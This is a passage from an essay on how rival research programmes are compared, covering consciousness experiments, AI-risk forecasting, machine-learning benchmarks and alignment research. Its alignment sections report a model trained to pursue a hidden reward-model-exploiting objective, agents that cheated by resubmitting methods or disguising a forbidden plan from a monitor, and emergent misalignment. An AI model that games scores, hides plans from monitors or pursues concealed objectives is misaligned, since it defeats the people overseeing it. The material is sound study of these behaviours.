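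Neutral teams collected and analysed the data. For MRI and MEG, they tuned their methods on a third of the data and then ran the final analysis on the rest. The teams were not quite separate from the rival camps, because the consortium's list of contributions names Boly both as a proponent of integrated information theory and as a leader of the Wisconsin site, which recorded from some of the patients.

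### What passed and what failed

| Prediction | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Passed | Mixed: prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects, but hardly showed which way a face was turned |
| Duration | Passed, but information about orientation faded early | Failed: no ignition when the picture disappeared |
| Connection | Failed: synchrony was brief | Failed on the agreed measure, though another measure gave the predicted result |

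For the content test, a program learned to tell faces from objects using the electrode recordings, a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. It was right more than 95% of the time with electrodes at the back of the brain and about 70% of the time with prefrontal ones. It could also tell which way a face was turned using the electrodes at the back, but not the prefrontal ones. With prefrontal MEG signals, accuracy on face direction was 35%, against 33% for guessing, and even that small advantage may have come from signals that leaked in from the back of the brain.

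In the test of duration, 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain kept recording activity for as long as the picture was on the screen. This was enough to pass, because the consortium had agreed on lenient rules under which a theory survived if the pattern appeared for any one feature of the picture. Information about a face's orientation was gone from this region after half a second, although people could presumably still see which way the face was turned.

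The workspace theory did worse. Of the 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses to its appearance and disappearance. The analysis could detect that pattern, since it found it in ten electrodes in visual areas.

Both theories failed the test of how brain areas connect. Areas at the back of the brain synchronised early, briefly and at lower frequencies than the integrated information side had predicted, and synchrony with the prefrontal cortex did not match the workspace prediction either. The team then tried a measure based on signal strength and found the prefrontal connection at about the time the workspace side had predicted. Nobody had registered that measure as the test, so the result is a good reason for another experiment but does not count as a pass for the workspace theory.

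### How each side read the results

The integrated information side concluded that the results supported its main claim, that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. It blamed the missing synchrony largely on thin coverage, with only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. It also objected that the team had relaxed the registered rule for choosing electrodes, which was meant to include only sites that stayed active. Ferrante and colleagues say a stricter selection gave similar results. They accept that coverage was limited but still call the missing synchrony the most direct challenge to the theory.

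*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper on how researchers measure consciousness, reports that the workspace side has also published its own interpretation of the results. That side can cite the connection result and the finding that prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects even when they were irrelevant to the task. It has a harder time explaining the missing response at the end of a picture. People's experience clearly changed when the screen went blank, and the theory's supporters had said that such a change should update the workspace.

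The consortium declined to announce a winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

### Did the predictions follow from the theories?

Ferrante and colleagues admit that a theorist could respond to a failed prediction by changing the claims about the brain and keeping the core of the theory. Integrated information theory does not depend on the back of the brain being special, and its proponents say that any prefrontal region with the right kind of wiring could contribute to consciousness too. The global workspace also includes areas outside the prefrontal cortex, which the consortium left out because the theories disagreed less about them.

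A failed prediction should still lower confidence in a theory's core, by an amount that depends on how closely the prediction is tied to the core. Suppose someone is 80% confident in the core. She thinks a predicted result has a 70% chance of appearing if the core is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. If the result clearly fails to appear, her confidence should drop to about 63%. If the core had guaranteed the result, she would have to give up the core. These numbers are invented. Supporters and critics who assign different probabilities can agree that a prediction failed and still disagree about how much it matters.

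The argument soon became hostile. The consortium announced its first results in June 2023. In September, 124 scholars signed an open letter claiming that integrated information theory should be labelled pseudoscience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the label inflammatory, and Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge and tried to draw constructive lessons from the clash. The collaboration is some evidence against the charge, because the theory's leading supporters let other people test a prediction that they had publicly agreed could fail, and the prediction failed. It is weaker evidence that the theory's core is testable.

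*Beyond Cortical Signatures* raises more concerns about measurement than about the theories. Some other theories also hold that the prefrontal cortex supplies what people see, so the same failures count against them. The study could therefore challenge a group of theories that share a prediction without showing which of them is wrong, or whether any theory outside the group is right.

### Further rounds

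The consortium has registered a second experiment and released the data from the first. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026), Gibbons, McBride and colleagues describe how they will test the same two theories in monkeys and mice. Proponents of integrated information theory hope that denser recordings in animals will settle the question of synchrony. They may be right about the coverage problem, but they would find a failure in animals much harder to explain away.

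Another collaboration, INTREPID, compares theories that have less in common. They are integrated information theory and two others. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of one of those two, the theory that what people experience can change only when they actively sample the world, for example by moving their eyes or shifting their attention.

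Participants stare at the centre of a moving pattern until a small target seems to vanish. In one condition they then move their eyes to where the target was. In the other they keep their eyes still while the whole display moves, so that the same image falls on the eye. If active sampling matters, the target should reappear sooner when people move their eyes.

Supporters of the other two theories predict either the same effect or no difference, and with less confidence, because their theories have few implications for eye movements. If the target does reappear sooner, that would be almost no evidence against their theories. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that tests for which every theory yields a prediction may concern only a peripheral part of each theory. They plan to run several experiments, each aimed mainly at one theory, and to weight every result by how confident each side was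 beforehand.

Even a good joint test may not change the minds of the people who designed it. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 survey of researchers who had taken part in such projects, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they now knew when their own idea held and when their rival's did. That knowledge is useful to other researchers, who have to decide which theory to work on and may be less attached to either.

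### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried the method on a question that laboratory experiments can't settle. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week discussion among 22 people in the spring of 2023 about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

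Eleven participants were worried about AI and eleven were sceptical. The worried participants were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events in general. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant.

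The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%, but many people who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Three of the six worried participants who became less worried said it was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

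The groups also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find a system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair with one person from each group by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

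They give an example of how much a fairly good crux could shift people's estimates. A worried person who starts at 25% thinks some event has a 20% chance. If it happens, she drops to 6.2%, and if not, she rises to 29.7%. A sceptic who starts at 1% has a different crux, also with a 20% chance, and moves to 3.4% if the event happens and 0.4% if it doesn't. The sceptic stays below 4% either way, and the worried person most likely ends up slightly more worried.

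The cruxes did so little partly because the groups cared about different ones. The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Each side could have settled its own uncertainties without persuading the other.

The groups understood each other's arguments well and agreed on some major questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. When asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, the worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument, while the worried group reasoned from what had happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived.

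Another good crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that she has learned something new. Following her is reasonable if she has, but in Assaad's simulations, groups that exchanged only opinions did worse than groups that did not communicate.

These forecasts are dated because AI systems have changed a great deal since 2023. The study's journal version, Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, mentions the "limits" of adversarial collaboration in its subtitle, while the original report's subtitle mentioned "potential and pitfalls". The institute has since surveyed a broader range of experts about AI progress. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, objected that one question offered three scenarios for 2030 and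 no way to reject all of them. Rivals who wrote the questions together might catch this kind of mistake.

### What joint design can supply

Jointly designed experiments are most useful for giving rival researchers the same observations. The two consciousness camps disagreed about which electrodes to include and what the results meant, but both were working from the same recordings, which anyone can now analyse.

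Testing rival theories on agreed predictions can supply part of shared scoring. Rivals can agree beforehand what will count as a pass, as the Cogitate group did and as two alignment researchers did with less effort by betting on mathematical olympiad results. They may still disagree about how much a pass or a failure matters to the theory. Ferrante and colleagues say the field urgently needs a formal way to combine results that takes this into account. INTREPID's confidence ratings are a step towards one, because each side has to state in advance how much it has at stake.

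Whether feedback comes in time depends mostly on the subject. The Cogitate group took seven years from its first meeting to publication, partly because of the pandemic, but it chose questions that an experiment could answer. The AI risk group also looked for questions with early answers and found many, but those answers had little bearing on what would happen by 2100.

Rival researchers have to share a problem before they can test their theories this way. The Cogitate camps both wanted to explain conscious experience and had already made conflicting claims about the brain. Working together helped them turn those claims into precise predictions. Researchers can't register rival predictions if their theories make no conflicting claims about anything they can observe.

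## Shared scores in machine learning and alignment research

The Cogitate researchers could test each other's theories because the theories made conflicting claims about the brain. Machine learning researchers often need less agreement to compare their approaches. They set a task and a scoring rule, then let people compete for the best score using any method.

### The common task method

In *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (2016), the linguist Mark Liberman describes the common task method, in which researchers compare their approaches in an open competition, using shared training data and a formal measure of success. Most people now call a common task a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides a benchmark into a problem, a standard dataset, a score and a public leaderboard.

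One famous benchmark, MNIST, is a collection of images of handwritten digits. Researchers train a program on some of the images, labeled with the correct digits, and then test it on others. The score is the share of test images it identifies correctly.

The test images have to be new to the program, because one that only memorised the training images would get all of those right but do little better than guessing on new ones. In a strict competition, a referee therefore keeps the test data secret, runs each entry on it and reports only the score. But Hardt (2025) points out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that researchers have often put their test sets online for everyone to use, against the advice of statisticians, and that benchmarks have worked surprisingly well anyway.

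A common task meets the four conditions for learning from a neighbour's results. Competitors work on the same problem, can read each other's scores, agree that a higher score is better, and see the results before the next round.

### How speech recognition adopted it

By 1970, speech recognition had a bad reputation in the United States. John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, had chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he attacked speech recognition in a letter to a journal, comparing its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. According to Liberman's *Fred Jelinek*, his main complaint was that researchers didn't build on past work. Pierce called the work "an experience, not an experiment," because researchers would build an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons,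 and nobody learned anything definite from it.

Fred Jelinek, who went to IBM in 1972 to work on speech recognition, avoided this complaint. His group compared algorithms on the same training and test data, using a fixed score that a computer could calculate. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, later turned this practice into a competition between laboratories.

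DARPA had its own reasons to want a score. For decades it had given large grants, with few conditions, to a small group of AI researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research based on interviews, archives and a count of publications, quotes an account of how programme managers judged this work in the 1980s. The managers often lacked the expertise to assess it, so they watched for nervous speakers and signs that the audience was lost.

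In 1985 a programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed that teams should compete to transcribe recordings they had not heard. The team that got the most words right would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987, with two entries. Carnegie Mellon entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical program that works out which words are most likely to have produced a recording.

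BBN's program won by a small margin, which could have been luck. The next year, DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach won easily. Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists who preferred theory had dismissed them as "dumb engineering".

The score was crude, because a program lost as much for leaving out "not" as for leaving out "the". Koch and Peterson think it still settled a question that years of argument had not, by showing that statistical programs handled the ambiguity of real speech better.

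It settled only part of the dispute, however. A linguist who wanted to know how people understand speech could accept every score and still think hidden Markov models explained nothing. Pierce had believed that engineers should wait for the science. Liberman thinks the engineering came first, since decades of small improvements made speech recognition and machine translation usable without any major breakthrough, and linguists can now use the resulting tools to study language on a much larger scale. As in photosynthesis research, work judged by one standard ended up helping people who used another.

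At first, many researchers complained that the contests' frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. Liberman lists several benefits that won them over. Newcomers could join easily because DARPA supplied the task and the data, researchers came to share goals and assumptions, and steadily improving scores justified steady funding. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, says that no other kind of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

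### Agreement and monoculture

Before the contests, AI researchers disagreed about what a good theory should do. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wanted programs that reasoned as people do, John McCarthy wanted formal logic, Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple parts, and Frank Rosenblatt built networks modelled on the brain. McCarthy said of these rival schools, "We tend to have these separate empires." Some researchers valued likeness to the mind or brain, while others valued simplicity or mathematical rigour, and experiments could not settle which mattered more.

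According to Koch and Peterson, benchmarks ended this stalemate by making accuracy count more than other values. Researchers could disagree about what intelligence was as long as they agreed that a program that made fewer mistakes was better at the task.

This did not immediately narrow the range of methods. In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods scored about equally well, so researchers could choose between them for other reasons, such as ease of explanation or mathematical guarantees. Papers often included a graph of how accuracy rose with the number of training examples, so a program could also stand out by learning from little data.

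The change came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a contest to label photographs from the ImageNet collection. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's. Its design resembled that of a 1989 network, but its builders trained it on graphics chips and made it far larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. Researchers learned that they could reliably raise their scores by using bigger networks and more data.

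Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords linked to five approaches. From 2013 the rate of papers on neural networks rose sharply while the rates for the other approaches stayed flat, so the other approaches made up a shrinking share of a fast-growing field. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which can be very productive but leaves little variety.

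They blame the narrowing of research partly on the incentives that benchmarks create. If a researcher needs a record score to publish in the best places, the safest plan is to start from the current best method and improve it slightly. They also blame the cost of large networks, which moved power to the companies with the most data and computers, and those companies preferred the predictable gains from scale. A count of papers can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show how much benchmarks would have narrowed research without the companies.

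Some narrowing is also desirable in a network model. Transient diversity should end once the better option is known, and neural networks really were better at labelling photographs. The stronger complaint is that neural networks won on accuracy, while researchers who cared more about explanation, simplicity or learning from little data lost much of the work that would have served them. Koch and Peterson think it is impossible to know whether the field would have done better without benchmarks, and they accept that the monoculture may have brought AI closer to its founders' original goal.

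There is also a good case that benchmarks rescued a neglected idea. Neural networks had fallen out of favour by the early 2000s, but a small group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on them. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) carried a lot of stigma, and that it took striking results on a benchmark everyone understood to start changing minds. Similarly, in the tomato example, a few gardeners kept planting the new variety until its record persuaded the others.

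A benchmark can also mislead everyone at once. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging machine learning research by its ideas, cites evidence that the winning method often depends on which test set researchers use, and that chance variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gains. The whole field sees the same leaderboard, so it resembles Zollman's complete network, in which a few unlucky results reach everyone and can lead them all to stop testing a good method.

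Who chooses the test also matters. In the speech contests, a funder set the test and outside teams competed. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes today's AI research as a closed cycle in which the people who decide how to evaluate systems also build the systems and benefit when others adopt them.

### Finding an objective that someone planted

Some alignment researchers now compete on shared tests too. In an auditing exercise, one team trains a model to pursue a secret objective, and other teams try to find out what it is.

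Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise of this kind at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Reward models are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers taught a language model a list of errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks for an irrelevant feature of an answer, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model learned to do whatever it had been taught reward models would score highly, including things that its training had never rewarded.

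Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. Three discovered its objective through a mix of examining its internal activations, trying to provoke revealing behaviour and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

The exercise scores whether a team finds the right objective, which the organisers know because they planted it. Researchers can therefore compare very different methods without agreeing on a theory of what an objective is. A team that studies activations and a team that reads training data can both see who found the planted objective.

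The organisers decided who could enter and how much access each team had. There were only four teams, and they combined several methods and differed in skill, so the result is better evidence for the value of access than for that of any one method. Later exercises have used AI agents as auditors, which allows many more attempts, and collections of models with different planted behaviours, which makes it harder to do well by luck.

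A successful audit of a planted objective doesn't show that the same methods would find one that arose by accident in ordinary training. An accidental objective might leave fewer traces in the training data, or be a mixture of tendencies too vague to state in a sentence. Shard theorists would expect something like the second. Auditors in an exercise also know that there is something to find. If they find nothing in a real audit, they have to decide whether the model is safe or they have missed something.

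### Interpretability methods and simple baselines

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have proposed many ways of steering language models, including the technique behind Turner's cheese vector. They often showed that a method worked without comparing it with the obvious alternative of asking the model for what they wanted.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *AxBench*, a benchmark with two tasks. In the first, a method has to make a model include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers. In the second, the method has to detect from the model's activations whether a text contains a concept.

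For steering, another language model gives each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any mark is zero, so an answer that mentions the bridge in every line but ignores the user's question scores zero.

Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than every method that changes its activations. Retraining the model on examples came next. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of features that researchers hope will match human concepts, had the most disappointing results. Much of the field had adopted them, but they were not competitive on either task. A much simpler method did very well at detection. It subtracts activations without the concept from activations with it, as was done for the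 cheese vector, but averages them over many texts.

Anyone with a steering or detection method can enter, because the benchmark is public and uses open models. Its simple baselines are the most useful part, because they show how much the complicated methods add. A researcher who knew only that sparse autoencoders can steer a model would probably have overestimated them.

The scores don't measure how well a method helps researchers understand the model, which is what many interpretability researchers want most. A prompt can make a model talk about a bridge without revealing how it represents bridges. Prompting would also be a poor way to find out whether a model is hiding something, since the model may not answer honestly. In the Anthropic audit, one of the winning methods was to examine activations with a sparse autoencoder. A method can therefore do badly in one competition and be useful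 in another, so poor steering results on *AxBench* alone are not a good reason to stop using sparse autoencoders for auditing.

### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) came closest to a common task for alignment. In the study, AI agents called automated alignment researchers compete, each trying to train a small language model out of one bad habit.

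They chose ten such habits, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, obeying disguised harmful requests and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each habit they picked three to five existing benchmarks. A method's score is based on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closes. If a model answers 60% of questions truthfully before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap.

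The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which rewards a method only if it improves results on all the benchmarks. The three methods below are invented to show the effect and all have the same ordinary average.

| Method | Gap closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 80%, 60%, 10% | 50% | 36% |
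| C | 90%, 60%, 0% | 50% | 0% |

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on each habit for up to 48 hours, starting from a shared survey of earlier research. Each agent repeatedly picks a method, describes it in a short paper before seeing any results, trains the model for about half an hour on one graphics chip, and posts the score to a forum that all five can read.

The agents never see the benchmark questions and can't copy answers from a stronger model. A separate AI monitor reads their code before it runs, and another benchmark stays completely hidden from them until the end. Chen and colleagues also tested the best methods with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds long conversations with a model to try to bring out bad behaviour.

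The top method for each of the ten habits beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When tested with Petri, the chosen methods did better than no treatment for almost every habit and conversation length. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten habits, and participants could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven habits, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

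Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents could learn from every result. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 methods, so it benefits from luck. Suppose 150 methods all actually close 20% of the gap, and measurement error typically moves a score up or down by 3 points. The best of them would then appear to close about 28%.

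For three of the seven habits, no human idea scored above zero without making the model noticeably worse at other things, so the human ideas were a weak comparison there. For the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average. Researchers at the leading AI companies might also have done better, since they have more time and resources. But the agents cost only about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

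They also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Every run began with a survey of human research, so this shows only that the agents did not need a person to choose which part of that research to pursue, not that human ideas are useless.

### Variety among the agents

The agents converged on similar methods. Of the methods they tried against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Against power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. This looks like a small monoculture that formed within two days, although it is less surprising given that all the agents ran on the same model and read the same survey. They still changed methods on two other habits, switching to preference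 optimisation when it began to score better.

Greater variety did not clearly help. The variety of ideas stayed level or fell slightly during the runs while the scores kept rising. Chen and colleagues then ran two more agents restricted to methods that an AI judge rated as novel. These methods scored as well as or better than the ordinary ones on the benchmarks. Under Petri, the novel method did much better against power seeking but worse against sycophancy.

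Communication seems to have mattered more. When the agents working on sycophancy could no longer read each other's results, they closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. Zollman's simulations would suggest the opposite if the agents were in danger of settling too early. But each version of this test was a single run, and the five agents may have had too little time for early agreement to do much harm.

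The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues expect that more determined ones could do more damage.

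### What the score misses

In principle, any researcher could enter this competition, because Chen and colleagues published their code and benchmarks. But an entry has to be a program that trains a model in about half an hour, so researchers working in a framework whose results are theorems would have to write such a program first.

The score also covers only part of what a good method should do. The evaluator checks for side effects by testing mathematics, college-level knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, so damage to other skills can go unnoticed. A method can also pass if it makes the tested skills somewhat worse, because it fails only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the trained model lies below the one for the original. On a 500-question test, a method that lowered the score from 70% to 64% would pass because the two intervals would still overlap.

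Chen and colleagues also tried the agents on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data that would improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on all ten habits together. It needed only about 2,400 training examples to bring the model to 65% under Petri, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Petri was an independent check in the main experiments, but here the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so a similar score is weaker evidence that the two models behave similarly elsewhere. Anthropic also trains its released models against problems outside these ten.

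### Work that follows the score

A score can distort research by rewarding work that raises the score without improving what it is meant to measure, and by drawing people away from problems that have no score.

When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests, but they mostly did when the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. Different tests of the same habit have different weaknesses, so exploiting all of them is harder than fixing the habit. A funder who wants a shared score for alignment should therefore pay for several tests and keep one hidden.

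Several tests of the same kind don't help with the second problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much important alignment work is fuzzy and hard for people to supervise. If AI agents take it over, their results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and everyone would wrongly believe the next model was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work, and say they chose habits with existing benchmarks partly because automation is safer there.

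Measurable problems also take fewer resources to work on. An agent can test hundreds of methods on a fixed benchmark in half an hour each, but a failure that appears only when a model works alone for several days might take many long runs to observe even once. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research will progress more slowly than AI capabilities because results on capabilities are easier to get.

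It is too early to say whether alignment research is narrowing in the way Koch and Peterson describe, because they could draw on 25 years of publications, while the alignment tests described here date from 2025 and 2026. Narrowing would probably do a different kind of harm there. AI researchers who neglected methods that were easier to explain mostly knew what they were giving up, but alignment researchers who worked only on known failures might not find out what they had missed until a model did something that nobody had tested for.

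Wilson proposes continually making new benchmarks as old ones wear out. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would speed this up considerably by turning a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a reliable test, but someone would still have to notice the first examples. Auditing exercises let researchers practice noticing failures, but only ones that another team has already thought of.

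## Whether the three frameworks can be compared, and what would make them comparable

Chen and colleagues could rank their agents' methods because every method was for the same task. Shard theory, natural abstractions and infra-Bayesianism do not yet share a task, and their supporters may not even disagree with each other.

### Rivals or parts

Two theories are rivals if they can't both be right. The three frameworks mostly answer different questions, so they could all be right. Suppose a company trains a household robot to water plants. The robot might learn roughly its owners' concept of a plant, as Wentworth expects. It might also learn a tendency to water plants that is strong in the greenhouse and weak in the kitchen, as Turner and Pope expect. And when it can't predict what its owners will do, it might do best to follow the cautious rule that Kosoy and Appel recommend.

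Shard theory and infra-Bayesianism would conflict if somebody claimed that training turns capable systems into infra-Bayesian agents. Shard theorists think a trained agent has several values that depend on the situation, while an infra-Bayesian agent has a single reward function from the start. This difference alone doesn't put them in conflict, because infra-Bayesianism is about how an agent should choose, and a mouse with two goals doesn't refute it.

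The frameworks do compete for people and money. A student who spends three years learning infra-Bayesian mathematics can't spend those years on maze experiments. Her choice depends on which question she thinks matters most for alignment, and she can't learn that from any of the three groups' results so far.

### A payoff nobody can sample

Avoiding a catastrophe from advanced AI seems a natural shared payoff, since supporters of all three frameworks want it, but people can't learn from it through repeated trials. Agents in a bandit model can try an option thousands of times, while people get at most one try at avoiding an existential catastrophe. If they fail, nobody will be left to switch to a better framework.

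A good outcome would not be very informative either, because the world could get through the arrival of very capable AI thanks to any of the frameworks or none of them. Suppose that work on one framework would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Detecting that difference reliably by counting catastrophes would require observing roughly 13,500 worlds with the framework and as many without it.

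Researchers therefore judge progress by stand-ins. Turner's team treats successful forecasts and edits of a network's behaviour as progress, Wentworth uses theorems and signs that networks converge, and Kosoy uses better regret bounds. Choosing between these stand-ins would require knowing how well each one tracks the risk of catastrophe, and nobody can measure that.

### What each group predicted

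If the frameworks can't be scored by their final aim, they might still be compared by how well they predicted what researchers have found. A good test case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They took a safety-trained chat model and trained it further on insecure code. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the model could then give misaligned answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". Researchers have since produced the same effect with other narrow training data, including risky financial advice.

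*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict emergent misalignment in a pre-registered survey. There also seems to be no published forecast of it from any of the three frameworks.

Supporters can still interpret the result. A shard theorist could say that the extra training strengthened a general tendency to be harmful, because that tendency had helped to produce the insecure code. But if the model had stayed harmless outside programming, she could have said that the new tendency was active only in programming, so either outcome would give her explanation very little support.

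The table separates three cases. In a published prediction, supporters said beforehand what would happen. A later reading is an explanation that supporters could offer afterwards, whether or not they have published it. "No claim" means the framework gives no reason to expect the finding or its opposite.

| Finding | Shard theory | Natural abstractions | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on narrow bad examples causes broad misbehaviour | Later reading: training strengthened a general tendency | Later reading: the model has a general concept of bad behaviour | No claim |
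| A model taught to exploit some errors in reward models also exploits others | No claim: Turner treats cheating on tests as a separate matter | No claim | No claim |
| The maze mouse goes for cheese in some places and the corner in others | Published prediction, in part | Later reading: the mouse has something like our concept of cheese | No claim |
| Different networks come to represent things in similar ways | No claim | Published prediction, though researchers dispute how to measure it | No claim |
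| Regret grows roughly as √N in certain problems | No claim | No claim | Proved from the theory's own assumptions |

No row contains published predictions from two frameworks, so none of these findings could persuade a supporter of one framework to prefer another. The Cogitate researchers, by contrast, had three pairs of conflicting predictions to test.

The many "no claim" cells aren't evidence that a framework is false. Suppose someone gives infra-Bayesianism a 30% chance of being right about how capable agents should learn, and thinks emergent misalignment was 10% likely whether or not the framework is right. The chance that the framework is right and the finding appears is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the chance that it is wrong and the finding appears is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. Since 0.03 is 30% of the 0.10 total, her credence after the finding is still 30%. She is like the gardener whose neighbour's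 verdicts are unrelated to hers.

This would change if the frameworks were rivals. Suppose exactly one of three theories must be true, and each has a credence of one third. A result that is 90% likely under one theory and 50% likely under each of the other two then appears. Credence in the first theory rises to 47%, and credence in each of the others drops to 26%. The three alignment frameworks aren't rivals in this sense, so a success for one doesn't lower the credence in the others.

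Someone who wants to know how trained networks behave may still sensibly leave a framework that contains no claims about them. She would be judging its usefulness to her, and could believe all its theorems.

People who agree on a finding may still disagree about whether it is good news. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy* treats the finding that one bad habit can bring others with it as a worrying sign of how little researchers understand about what models learn from their training data. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it a minor positive update, because one good habit might also bring others with it. Weak AI systems may therefore turn out more useful than Yudkowsky and Soares had expected, though they don't think this will help much with more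 capable ones.

### Soares's question for every plan

Soares had tried to judge alignment plans by a single measure four years earlier, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which carries out and funds alignment research. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he went through more than a dozen plans and asked whether each would help with what he considers the central problem.

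Nate Soares expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will carry over to all kinds of new situations, while the good behaviour its designers trained into it will not. He calls this the sharp left turn. He compares it to evolution, which shaped people to leave descendants, but people then became clever enough to invent birth control.

To show what a solution would look like, he imagines an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody wants this, but diamond is easy to define. If an AI kept pursuing it after becoming very capable, that would show that someone had learned to point such a system at a chosen target. He thinks we have basically no idea how to do that.

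Soares asked what each plan would achieve if it succeeded on its own terms, which let him rate its relevance separately from its chance of working. He doubted the key claim of natural abstractions and didn't expect the research to succeed, but he praised it for attacking the real problem, because understanding an alien mind's concepts would be a first step towards directing that mind at one of them. He said less about Kosoy's work, which he counted among about three MIRI-supported approaches that attack part of the problem. He guessed that at the pace of the previous decade such research would need a century.

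He judged that at least nine other approaches either assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it. He thought two more would do little to help with the hard part but might make AI slightly safer if other research solved it.

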